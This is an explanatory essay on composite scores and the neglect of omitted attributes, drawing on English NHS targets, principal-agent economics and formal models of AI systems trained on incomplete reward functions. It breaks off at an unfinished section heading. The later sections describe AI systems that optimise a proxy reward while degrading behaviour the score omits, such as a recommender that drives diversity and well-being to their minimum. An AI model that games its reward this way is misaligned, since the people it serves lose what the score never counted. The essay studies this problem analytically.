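# Composite quality scores and the neglect of what they leave out

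## What a composite score is and how it can leave things out

A composite score is one number that combines weighted measures of several qualities of a service, a product or a piece of work. Examples include hospital league tables, many teacher evaluations, the indices dairy farmers use to choose bulls, and the scores developers use to train and compare AI models. Each quality that people care about, such as accuracy, safety or politeness, is an attribute. An omitted attribute is one that matters but carries no weight in the score, and nearly every score has some. When pay, prices or the release of a product depend on the score, the people responsible for it have a reason to work on what it measures, and the omitted attributes can get worse while the score goes up.

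Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in the English National Health Service (NHS), is a severe case. Digital Health's *Data blindness* recounts that the trust steadily improved its official rating for use of resources in the years after 2004. In 2009 the regulator, then the Healthcare Commission, found deficiencies at "virtually every stage" of emergency care. WiredGov's *Healthcare Commission highlights “appalling” emergency care at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* lists low staffing, inadequate nursing, a lack of equipment, and unqualified receptionists carrying out the first checks on arriving patients. The Commission said the trust had lost sight of care while concentrating on its finances and on winning foundation status. The rating could improve despite these problems because it did not include nursing. Some of the trouble was older than the improving rating, since a review in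 2002 had already found too few nurses.

### From attributes to one number

To build a composite score, someone usually chooses the attributes, measures them, puts the measurements on one scale, gives each a weight and adds them up. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who build country rankings, adds further steps, such as filling in missing data and testing how far the results depend on the builder's choices. Under the *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27*, for example, NHS England, the body that runs the English health service, scores each metric from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), averages the scores, and uses fixed thresholds to place each trust in one of four segments.

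The choice of attributes determines the score's coverage, which is the share of the important attributes that it counts. The OECD advises builders to start with what they want to measure rather than the data they have, and warns that ignoring what is hard to measure can lead to bad policy. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2025/26* had a longer list of "contextual metrics", mostly on population health, prevention and health inequalities. Hospital boards could look at them and NHS England promised to consider them in its response, but they did not count towards a trust's segment score.

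Measuring something usually means finding a proxy, a quantity that stands in for it. The OECD gives the example of a country that has no data on how many employees use computers, so it counts how many have access to one instead.

The measurements then need a common scale, since adding a percentage to a satisfaction mark out of ten gives a meaningless total. One method subtracts the average of all providers and divides by the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average). Another places each provider on a scale from the worst performer to the best. Rescaling changes how much a given improvement adds to the composite score. Shwartz, Restuccia and Rosen (2015), in *Composite Measures of Health Care Provider Performance*, give an example with two recommended treatments. Across hospitals, use of the first has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and use of the second has one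 of 16. After rescaling, a hospital must raise its use of the first treatment by 8 points to gain one unit, and its use of the second by 16.

The OECD considers all weights to be value judgements, including equal weights, whichever statistical method produces them. Another example from Shwartz and colleagues illustrates this with a hospital that records three kinds of harm to patients. Harm A happens to 20 of the 100 patients at risk of it, harm B to 40 of 60, and harm C to 20 of 40. The composite is a weighted average of the three rates, so a lower score is better. The table shows the score under three weighting schemes and how it changes when the hospital prevents ten cases of one kind of harm.

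| Weights | Score at the start | 10 fewer of A | 10 fewer of B | 10 fewer of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.456 | 0.422 | 0.400 | 0.372 |
| By number of patients at risk | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| By number of cases of harm | 0.508 | 0.538 | 0.414 | 0.474 |

Equal weights favour work on harm C, because few patients are at risk of it and preventing ten cases lowers its rate a lot. Only the second scheme treats all cases alike. Under the third, a hospital that prevents ten cases of harm A gets a worse score, because having fewer cases of A shifts more of the weight to B, which has the highest rate.

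Weights can also change without anyone deciding to change them. English accident and emergency (A&E) departments have a target of dealing with 95% of patients within four hours, and the national figure is in effect an average across types of department, weighted by visits. In 2025-26, major departments dealt with 61% of patients within four hours, minor-injury units 97%, and the whole country 75%, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026). The national figure had risen by about four percentage points since 2022-23, but visits to minor-injury units had grown faster than visits to major departments. With the 2022-23 mix of visits, the 2025-26 departmental rates would have given a national figure about one point lower. So roughly a quarter of the rise came from a change in where patients went, which may be good policy, rather than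 from faster treatment in any department.

### Equal scores, unequal service

The last operation is usually plain addition. With measurements *x* and weights *w* that sum to one, the score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

An evaluator might score two medical advice phone lines out of 100 for speed, accuracy and courtesy, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

| | Speed | Accuracy | Courtesy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
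| North line | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| South line | 95 | 40 | 80 | 70 |

The South line answers quickly and pleasantly but is often wrong. Its score is 38 + 16 + 16 = 70, the same as the steadier line's. This kind of scoring is called compensatory, because a gain on one attribute can cancel a loss on another. In a sum, the weights set how much of one attribute makes up for a loss in another, though people tend to read them as statements of importance. Here, one point of speed offsets the loss of one point of accuracy, as do two points of courtesy.

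A builder who dislikes those rates has several alternatives. One is to raise each mark to the power of its weight and multiply the results instead of adding. The North line then stays at 70, but the South line falls to about 65, because a very low mark lowers the score more. A stricter alternative is a minimum standard, a level of one attribute that a provider must reach whatever the rest of its score. With a floor of 50 for accuracy, the South line fails. Some American states use "all-or-none" measures, which count a diabetic patient, for example, as a success only if the patient received every recommended element of care.

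A floor protects only the attribute it applies to. The English hospital framework has a financial override, under which NHS England places any trust in deficit in the third segment or below, however good its other results. NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, objects that patients choosing a hospital care about outcomes and waiting times, and may not realise that a trust with a lower rank can still give safe care.

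None of these methods accounts for an omitted attribute. Suppose the South line is also careless with callers' medical records. Confidentiality has no weight, so poor confidentiality doesn't lower the score, whether the marks are added or multiplied. Anyone who looks at the three marks can still see the 40 that the other marks compensate for, but neither the marks nor the score would show the carelessness with records.

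### What one number is good for

People often want a score that lets strengths compensate for weaknesses. *Where should Momma go?* (Phillips, Hawes and colleagues, 2007) points out that a resident cannot get skin care from one nursing home and continence care from another. Families and regulators therefore have to judge the home as a whole. Somebody will weigh the good against the bad in any case, and publishing the formula lets others see and dispute the weights.

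Composites can also be more reliable than single measures, which rest on few patients and are noisy. Shwartz and colleagues cite work by Scholle and colleagues on nine American health plans, in which no single quality measure could reliably evaluate more than 8% of physicians. An overall composite could reliably evaluate 15 to 20%. The OECD adds that a composite lets the public follow progress over time and fits more information into a limited space than a short list of separate indicators could.

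A composite also avoids crude pass-or-fail rules. Under a rule that requires a fixed level on every attribute, a provider who narrowly misses one level gets the same result as a provider who misses them all, and improvement above the required level or far below it gets no credit. When the composite is a sum, every improvement in a counted attribute raises the score.

A hospital can get a high composite score without excelling on most of the measures in it. In a study of 577 hospitals that Shwartz and colleagues describe, researchers sorted the hospitals into fifths on each of five measures and added up the positions. Many of the hospitals in the top 5% overall were in the best fifth on only two of the five measures. They were decent all-rounders rather than excellent hospitals, though a decent all-rounder may well be what a patient wants.

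### Four faults

Complaints about scores tend to run together four faults that have different causes and different cures.

Omission means that a measure leaves out an attribute. The four-hour A&E target, for example, leaves out how long patients wait beyond four hours, so a five-hour wait and a twenty-five-hour wait count the same. The National Audit Office reports that the share of patients waiting twelve hours or more rose from around 3% before COVID-19 to around 10% in 2025-26. An official analysis suggests that these patients are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who waited two hours, though sicker patients may wait longer. Hackney Citizen's *A target that rewards the least sick* explains how a hospital can meet its four-hour target while 972 people wait more than half a day for a bed. These figures show how much a measure can miss, but they do not prove that hospitals sacrificed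 the longest waiters to the target, because four-hour performance also worsened over much of the same period. NHS England first set a numerical target for twelve-hour waits in 2025.

Misweighting means giving an attribute the wrong weight in the score. PSI-90, an American safety composite used to help set hospital payments, combines eight complications of hospital care. Shwartz and colleagues report the criticism that its weights are based on how often each complication happens, as if all were equally harmful.

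Exploitation means satisfying the measure without delivering the quality. The BBC's *Does the four-hour A&E target matter?* describes ambulances queuing outside because the clock starts only when hospital staff take over the patient's care. Hospitals could also exploit an American programme that scored them on two kinds of infection. A hospital that reported neither figure got the worst mark, but a hospital that reported one was marked on that one alone, so it could score higher by leaving out its worse figure.

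Falsification means that the data are false: a clerk enters three hours and fifty minutes for a patient who left after six.

The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. An auditor would catch the clerk but would find nothing wrong with the ambulance queue, where every recorded time is true. Closing the loophole in the infection reports would not improve an attribute that nobody measures. Adding a measure corrects an omission, but it also gives people one more thing to exploit.

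### Whether counted attributes stand for uncounted ones

Leaving attributes out of a composite score does little harm when the counted attributes are a fair sample of the rest. For example, a student who is good at mathematics does well on most mathematics tests because one ability affects all the results, so an examiner can drop a test without losing much information. Statisticians call such an ability a reflective construct, meaning that its indicators share a common cause. Socioeconomic status is a formative construct, meaning that its indicators make it up. These include education, income, occupation and residence, which do not necessarily rise and fall together, so dropping one changes what the score means. Shwartz and colleagues judge that most health care composites are formative.

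Phillips and colleagues cite a study of nursing homes that compared an indicator of residents' falls with 24 other indicators of quality. The average correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and seven of the 24 correlations were negative. They argue that improving a home's skin care does not in itself change its use of feeding tubes. You can therefore infer almost nothing about the rest of a home's care from its record on falls. This does not show that homes which work on falls neglect other things. A correlation near zero is as much evidence against a trade-off as against a common cause, and it comes from comparing homes, not from observing what changes when someone starts paying for fewer falls.

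Other indicators are more closely related. In more than 3,200 American hospitals, 15 measures of whether patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia got the recommended treatment reflected one underlying quality to a statistically significant degree. But that quality may be only weakly related to patients' outcomes. In a study of 334 hospitals that Shwartz and colleagues also discuss, Eapen and colleagues found that a composite of six such measures for heart attacks had no correlation with readmissions and a correlation of only about −0.25 with death rates, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in death rates between hospitals.

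Even a strong correlation can fail once people act on it. If a hospital raises its score by hiring and training better nurses, unmeasured care should improve along with measured care, because better nursing is a common cause of both. This is called complementarity, where work on a rewarded attribute also improves an unrewarded one. If the hospital instead drills its staff on the scored items, the score rises but the common cause doesn't change, much as coaching on past papers raises a mark without teaching much mathematics. The idea has several origins in the 1970s. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, wrote in 1975 about organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. The same year, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more weight a social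 indicator carries in decisions, the more prone it is to corruption and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

### What hangs on the score

How hard people push on a score depends on its use, and so does what gives way.

When the score decides a reward, such as a bonus, a hospital payment or a place in a public ranking, the people doing the work may shift their time and attention from unrewarded attributes to rewarded ones. This effect is known as effort substitution, and economists have derived it formally. In AI training, the score often comes from a reward model, which gives each output a single score. Training then pushes that score up, which puts at risk every aspect of the system's behaviour that the score misses.

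Regulators of telephone, electricity and water companies often set a price cap in advance and let the firm keep whatever it saves in costs. Cutting a repair crew is then profitable unless the firm loses money when its measured service quality falls, so the spending most at risk is on quality that the regulator does not score.

Choosing which model to release by its composite score can also worsen qualities that the score leaves out, even if nobody neglects them on purpose. Suppose an AI developer has twenty candidate versions of a model and releases the one with the highest composite, which gives no weight to calibration (the agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right). If some versions gained their points in ways that made their calibration worse, the choice will favour those versions.

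## Economic models of rewarded and unrewarded effort

Economists study effort substitution with principal-agent models, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work that the principal cannot fully observe. A school authority and a teacher stand in this relation, as do a homeowner and a builder. In most of the early models the agent had a single task and chose only how hard to work at it. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of the field, gives the standard result. If pay is a salary plus a share b of output, the best share is

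b = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″),

where r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the amount of luck in output and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. When luck matters a lot, a large share would expose the agent to too much risk, so the best share is small. When output follows effort closely, it is near 1.

When the agent has only one task, the theory says that an employer with a good measure of output should tie pay closely to it. Yet many employers have good measures and pay fixed wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, offered an explanation by giving the agent more than one task. Their leading example was a dispute at the time over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the test.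 A one-task model cannot represent the opponents' worry, because the teacher has no other task to neglect. With two tasks, a bonus affects both how hard the teacher works and what the teacher works on.

### Two tasks and one bonus

A small version of the model shows how this happens. A teacher puts effort e₁ into basic skills, which a test measures, and effort e₂ into creative thinking, which nobody measures. The teacher's cost of effort is

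½(e₁² + e₂²) + γe₁e₂ − m(e₁ + e₂).

The squared terms mean that each task gets more tiring the more of it the teacher does. The parameter m is the satisfaction the teacher gets from a unit of work, so the teacher does some work even without a bonus. The parameter γ measures how much the tasks compete. If γ is positive, an extra hour on basic skills makes an hour on creative thinking harder to fit in or more tiring.

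Pay is a salary plus a bonus of β for each unit of e₁. The teacher adds effort to each task until another unit would cost more than it brings, so that

e₁ + γe₂ = m + β and e₂ + γe₁ = m.

Solving the two equations gives

e₁ = (m + β − γm) / (1 − γ²) and e₂ = (m − γ(m + β)) / (1 − γ²).

The table shows the results with m = 1. Each cell gives effort on basic skills first and effort on creative thinking second.

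| Bonus β | Competing tasks (γ = 0.5) | Independent tasks (γ = 0) | Complementary tasks (γ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 and 0.33 | 1.5 and 1 | 2.67 and 2.33 |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 3.33 and 2.67 |

When the tasks compete, the bonus eventually leads the teacher to stop teaching creative thinking, even though the teacher enjoys it as much as before and nobody penalises it. Each extra unit of e₁ makes a further unit of e₂ harder, and the teacher gives up γ units of e₂ for every unit of e₁ gained. If γ is zero, the bonus doesn't affect creative thinking, and if γ is negative, the bonus improves it.

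Whether the loss matters depends on how much creative thinking is worth. Suppose one unit of it is worth v units of basic skills. If v is greater than 1/γ, which is 2 in the first column, raising the bonus lowers the total value of the teaching before effort costs. If creative thinking is worth three times as much as basic skills, raising the bonus from 0 to 1 lowers total value from 2.67 to 2, even though effort on the tested skills triples. If creative thinking and basic skills are worth the same, total value rises from 1.33 to 2. So a decline in an omitted attribute does not by itself make the bonus a mistake.

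The case for a large bonus gets weaker once the teacher's effort counts as a cost. If a unit of basic skills is worth 1 and a unit of creative thinking is worth v, the bonus that maximises total value minus effort costs is β = 1 − γv. With γ = 0.5, this bonus is 0.5 when the two tasks are equally valuable and zero when v = 2. Above v = 2, the school would ideally charge the teacher for time spent on the test. With γ = −0.5 and equally valuable tasks, the bonus is 1.5, which is more than the tested work is worth in itself, because that work also helps with creative thinking.

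Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a more general formula, in which luck in the measurements lowers the bonus further. It includes how the tasks interact in the agent's costs but not how they interact in producing value. Basic skills and creative thinking may well be more useful to a pupil together than apart, but that gives the teacher no reason to teach both. Work on the measured task protects the unmeasured one by making it easier for the teacher.

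Substitution also requires some unrewarded effort to begin with. A teacher with m = 0 would put no effort into teaching creative thinking even without a bonus, so a bonus for basic skills could not reduce that effort. Substitution is therefore a problem mainly among people who already do useful work that nobody rewards.

### Weak incentives, fixed pay and separate jobs

The simplest remedy is a weaker bonus. When tasks compete, the principal may do best to ignore even a perfectly accurate measure. The test in the example above has no error, but the best bonus is still zero when creative thinking is worth twice as much as basic skills. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recounts a contrary principle from the one-task theory, that a new signal is worth using in pay whenever it adds information about what the agent did.

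Holmstrom and Milgrom also show when the best contract has no bonus. They take the extreme case in which only the total amount of attention tires the agent, which corresponds to γ = 1. A builder renovating a house can give attention to finishing on time, which the owner can measure, or to courtesy and detail, which the owner can't put in a contract. Suppose the job is worthless if the builder neglects detail entirely. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all of the builder's attention, because both kinds of work are equally tiring and only one pays. On a fixed fee, the builder still works for as long as the work is agreeable. The builder also has no preference between the tasks, so the owner can ask for a sensible mix. A fixed fee is best here even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

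They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, while such clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. They concede that the bonuses may also be rare because homeowners often change the design halfway through, which voids the deadline. The result also depends on the builder doing a decent amount of work without a bonus, and on the tasks competing completely for the builder's effort. If they compete less, some bonus is usually worth having.

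Fixed pay may not remove the incentive either. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, note that teachers with no bonus may still teach to the test, because good scores suggest talent and can lead to a raise or a better class. To prevent this, a school would also have to stop using the scores in decisions about raises and class assignments. In some of their cases a stronger bonus works better, because it draws people away from activities that help their careers but do little for the employer.

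Another remedy is to give the tasks to different people. Suppose again that γ = 1, and that two teachers on fixed pay each supply one unit of effort and split it evenly. The school gets one unit of basic skills and one of creative thinking. If one teacher instead takes all the basic skills with a bonus of 1, and the other takes all the creative thinking on a fixed wage, the school gets two units of basic skills and still gets one of creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that, even when two workers are identical, the employer should give one of them the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker incentives and a lighter workload.

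They call the model a caricature of how firms design jobs, since nobody can make one person responsible for the speed of a piece of work and another for the care taken over it. Specialisation can also be less productive. With γ = 0.5, a mixed day is less tiring than a day spent on one task, so two all-round teachers with the best bonus produce more, after effort costs, than two specialists (4.33 against 3.5 when the tasks are equally valuable).

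Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) show that a firm that measures profit better than social impact may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than its investors do. The firm can then reward profit strongly without distorting the manager's choices. Likewise, if the teacher in the earlier example gets 1.5 units of satisfaction from creative thinking instead of 1, a bonus of 1 for basic skills leaves creative thinking at 0.67, the level an ordinary teacher supplies on fixed pay, and brings basic skills to 1.67. However, the school needs a way to recognise such a teacher before hiring.

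In the lecture, Holmström concludes that strong financial incentives inside firms can be "very dysfunctional" and that it is usually best to avoid them. His example is Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. This is falsification, which the two-task model does not cover, so the scandal supports weak incentives for a different reason than the model does. According to MIT Sloan's report on a talk he gave, Holmström also mentioned the Gulf oil spill, where excessive incentives for output may have led to compromises on safety. If they did, that would be the substitution the model describes.

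### Distortion as an angle

A composite score usually gives several attributes different weights, so a principal needs a way to measure how far the score as a whole departs from what matters. The accounting scholars Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie studied this in 1994 under the name "congruity". The economist George Baker had taken a different approach in a 1992 model, in which an agent faces changing circumstances and works hard at the wrong times because the performance measure doesn't reflect when effort is most useful. Holmstrom and Milgrom, who knew an earlier draft, noted that working in different circumstances is mathematically the same as working on different tasks. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described any performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk.

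Gibbons sets out a version with two tasks. The agent's efforts a₁ and a₂ produce value y and a measured result p:

y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, plus some luck in each.

The f numbers are what each kind of effort is worth, and the g numbers are how much it moves the measure. Effort costs ½a₁² + ½a₂², and the agent earns b for each unit of p. The agent therefore supplies bg₁ of the first effort and bg₂ of the second, following the measure whatever the work is worth. The best bonus rate is

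b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f| / |g|) cos θ.

Here f and g are arrows drawn from the same point, |f| and |g| are their lengths, and θ is the angle between them. The ratio of lengths only corrects for scale, since a measure that moves a lot for little real gain needs a smaller rate. The cosine is the alignment, which is 1 when the measure weighs every kind of effort in proportion to its worth and 0 when the measure and the value have nothing in common.

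The formula works for any number of attributes. Suppose four attributes are equally valuable and a score includes two of them at equal weight. Then f = (1, 1, 1, 1) and g = (1, 1, 0, 0), and the cosine is 2/(2 × √2), or 0.71, so θ is 45 degrees. The best bonus on this score achieves cos² θ, or half, of the net value possible with a perfect measure. Whenever the attributes are equally valuable and the score weights those it includes equally, cos² θ equals the score's coverage, so including three of the four would achieve 75%.

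Misweighting an attribute can lose less value than omitting it. If two attributes are equally valuable but one has three times the weight of the other, the cosine is 0.89 and the best bonus loses a fifth of the possible value. The agent supplies 1.2 units of effort on the more heavily weighted attribute and 0.4 on the other, where the ideal is 1 unit on each.

Different faults in a score can produce the same angle. The cosine is 0.71 both for a score that counts only one of two valuable tasks and for a score that counts one valuable task and one useless one. The best bonus rate is 1 in the first case but 0.5 in the second, because half of the effort the bonus induces there is wasted. The American retailer Sears had the second problem in its car repair shops, where it paid mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary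 repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

A score can correlate highly with the goal and still be poorly aligned with it. Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up the confusion between correlation and alignment, and gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and its firm's share price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may correlate strongly. But earnings leave out long-term investment, so a manager paid on earnings has a reason to neglect it.

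Kaarbøe and Olsen give the best rate for an agent who dislikes risk as |f||g| cos θ / (|g|² + rσ²), where rσ² accounts for risk. Either a wider angle or more luck lowers the rate, and reducing one often increases the other. For example, adding a small patient survey to a hospital's score might bring the score closer to what patients value but also make it vary more from year to year.

The angle has an important limit, as Gibbons acknowledges, because his cost function does not let the tasks compete for attention (γ = 0). In this model, omitted attributes get no effort before or after the bonus. The angle measures how much good a score fails to do, but whether the score does harm depends on γ. If the teacher's two tasks are equally valuable, the angle is 45 degrees in every column of the earlier table, yet creative thinking disappears in one column and improves in another.

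### When a partial reward helps

An agent's effort is often poorly balanced even before anyone introduces a bonus, unlike in the models discussed so far. Richardson's Harvard doctoral thesis, *Quality-based payment in health care* (2013), starts from the fact that patients already reward doctors by choosing between them, and that they can see some kinds of quality better than others. For example, most patients notice how much time a doctor spends with them, but few know whether the doctor prescribed an appropriate drug.

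In his model, two clinics compete for patients, who care about distance and about two equally valuable kinds of quality. A public payer pays each clinic a fixed fee per patient. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of observing the length of appointments and a 20% chance of observing the quality of prescribing. Longer appointments then attract four times as many patients as an equally valuable improvement in prescribing. If the fee is just high enough for the clinics to invest properly in appointments, they stop improving prescribing once a further improvement costs a quarter of what it is worth to the patient. A higher fee would improve prescribing but make appointments wastefully long.

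The payer can solve this by rewarding only prescribing. A payment equal to three quarters of prescribing's value to the patient brings both kinds of quality to the right level, and appointments need no bonus because patients already reward them. Richardson concludes that payers should reward what the existing system undersupplies, which may not be what matters most for health. He notes that major payers have instead included patients' experience of care, which patients observe best, in what they reward.

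His argument fits into the two-task example. Suppose that the teacher already earns s₁ for a unit of the measured task and s₂ for a unit of the unmeasured one, through reputation or the choices of parents. The best additional bonus is then

β = (1 − s₁) − γ(v − s₂).

The first bracket is the gap between what the measured task is worth and its existing reward, and the second is the same gap for the unmeasured task. With γ = 0.5 and v = 1, if the measured task already earns 0.2 and the unmeasured one 0.8, the best bonus is 0.7. If those rewards are swapped, the best bonus is −0.2, so any bonus for the measured task would do harm. When the unmeasured task already earns what it is worth, competition between the tasks is not a reason to withhold a bonus.

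This weakens the general case for low incentives but does not remove it. Richardson's solution works because the payer can measure the attributes that patients miss. If neither can observe an attribute, such as the phone line's care with callers' records, the solution does not protect it.

Including an attribute in a score may not protect it either. The blog Healthcare Economist summarises a 2016 paper by T. B. Sherry on doctors who provide several services, only some of which are rewarded. A reward is sure to increase a service only in the simplest schemes, which reward a single measure. When a scheme rewards several services, they compete with one another as well as with everything else, and any of them may fall. An unrewarded service is more likely to fall if competing unrewarded services are more profitable, and less likely to fall if doctors produce it jointly with a rewarded one.

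In the teacher example, effort on a task can fall even when the task is rewarded. If the score gives basic skills a weight of 1 and creative thinking a weight of 0.4, and γ = 0.5, a bonus of 0.5 on the total score lowers effort on creative thinking from 0.67 to 0.60. Effort on a task rises only if its weight is more than γ times the weight of the competing task. For this reason, Sherry suggests that payers might reward fewer measures and choose ones that also lead to other good care. This advice conflicts with the aim of high coverage, and the better choice depends on how strongly the tasks compete.

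### Predictions that data could refute

Since γ can be positive or negative, the two-task model is compatible with any change in an unmeasured attribute. A researcher who sees quality fall and concludes that the tasks must have competed hasn't tested the model. A test requires an independent reason to expect competition, such as a working day of fixed length, or complementarity, such as a single procedure that produces both results.

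Given such a reason, the model predicts that where tasks compete, the unmeasured one will decline further as the bonus grows, but only if the bonus increases work on the measured one. It would count against the model if a strong bonus greatly increased measured work in a fixed working day and careful independent checks found no loss elsewhere. A bonus too small to change anything does not test the model. Richardson makes this complaint about the health care schemes of his time, most of which offered providers little extra money for improving.

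In the one-task theory, the strength of an incentive depends on how well the employer can measure the task. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that it also depends on how well the employer can measure the agent's other tasks. They cite Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein's research on American electronics firms, in which difficulty in measuring an individual's sales best predicted that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. They also note that the owner of a McDonald's or Burger King franchise kept at least 90% of sales, while the manager of a similar company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. In their explanation, franchise owners look after the restaurant's long-term value because it belongs to them, whereas an employed manager with a strong sales bonus might let the restaurant deteriorate.

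This evidence fits the model but is weaker than a test, because the findings existed before the model did and people who buy a franchise may differ from people who apply for a manager's job. The model also predicts that employees who work from home will depend more on performance pay, which seemed to fit casual observation in 1991. The spread of salaried home working since 2020 seems to count against this prediction, unless employers have found other ways to measure what people do at home.

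Sherry's result suggests a sharper test for composite scores. When a scheme rewards several attributes, one with a low weight may get worse after the scheme begins, even though improving it would earn money. In the one-task theory, paying for a kind of work never reduces it. Evaluators could look for such declines in data the scheme already collects.

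## Mathematical models of AI systems given an incomplete objective

Developers often train an AI system with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the system might do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare writing such a rule to writing an employment contract. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Hardly any contract is complete, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot enforce terms about things nobody can observe. Reward functions have similar gaps for similar reasons. Developers overlook side effects, more careful design costs money, and nobody yet knows how to teach a system some of the developers' goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely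 unavoidable.

Many gaps in an AI system's objective are omissions. A developer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two: getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about unmeasured tasks to self-driving cars. A developer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly but not for cooperating with other drivers, so a weaker reward for speed may produce better driving overall.

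An incomplete contract differs from an incomplete reward function because law, custom and conscience add implied terms to the contract. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can consult outside norms as the worker does. The later mathematical models mostly describe what happens without implied terms.

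### Attributes that share a resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L. A person's utility U rises with each attribute. A robot, their word for any AI system, changes the world to increase a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. Each attribute has a lower bound, and the robot must satisfy a resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0. C increases with every attribute, so raising any of them uses some of a shared resource. The robot may take any path through the feasible states, as long as it eventually pushes the proxy to its maximum, or increases it without limit if there is no maximum.

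Under Theorem 1, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound if this process converges to a final state. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state is not necessarily bad, since the lower bounds may be tolerable.

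Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss can be made arbitrarily large. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded), so changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If this condition holds, fully optimising any proxy that omits an attribute brings utility down to any chosen level or below, provided the lower bound on any one of the omitted attributes is low enough. If the condition fails, this guarantee fails for at least some proxies.

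The loss is unlimited only because the bound can be as low as the argument needs. With fixed bounds, utility cannot fall below its value when every attribute is at its minimum. Take a world with two attributes, where utility is s₁ + s₂ and the constraint is

s₁ + e^s₁ + s₂ + e^s₂ ≤ 2.

Because of the exponential terms, each further unit of one attribute requires giving up more of the other. The best state is (0, 0), with a utility of 0. A robot that maximises only s₁ drives s₂ to its bound. If the bound is −10, s₁ reaches about 2.3 and utility falls to −7.7. If the bound is −100, s₁ reaches about 4.6 and utility falls to −95.4. With the lower bound, the robot gives up another 90 units of s₂ to gain 2.3 units of s₁. Applying the theorem to a real system therefore requires knowing which attributes the score omits and how bad each can get.

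### A recommender system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that chooses what to show people online. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of their values can sum to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

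Suppose the system starts with a feed that scores 1 on each of the two counted attributes and 7 on each of the two omitted ones. This uses the whole resource, since the squares of the scores add up to 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. The table shows what happens as the system raises the two counted attributes together and lowers the two omitted ones together.

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Utility |
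|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy improves the feed at first, because revenue and engagement start low and are easy to raise. Utility peaks at 20 and is back at its starting value when the proxy reaches 14. In the last stretch, the proxy gains only 1%, while diversity and well-being fall from 1 to 0. The proxy rises throughout, so a designer watching it would see steady progress.

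The paper presents this example as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but the constraint increases with an attribute only while the attribute is at or above zero. Below zero, its square grows as the attribute falls, so lowering well-being further would use resources instead of freeing them. The robot therefore has no reason to go below zero, and the loss is bounded (1.86 units from this starting point) rather than unbounded as in Theorem 2.

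Whether there is any loss depends on the starting point and on how many attributes the proxy counts. If all four attributes start at 1, much of the resource is unused and utility is 4, so the same proxy raises utility to 14.14. A proxy that counts three attributes ends with a utility of 17.3, which is higher than the original feed's. With J counted attributes, the final utility is 10√J, which ranges from 10 for one attribute to 20 for all four. Divided by the maximum of 20, this equals the cosine that measures a score's alignment in the economic models.

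In the economic models, work on one task could make another easier. This model rules that out because C increases with every attribute, so lowering one always leaves more room to raise the others. The model also lets the robot lower any attribute without changing the others. If a recommender could not raise engagement quality without also showing more varied content, diversity would not have to end at its minimum, and Theorem 1 would not apply.

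### What the remedies assume

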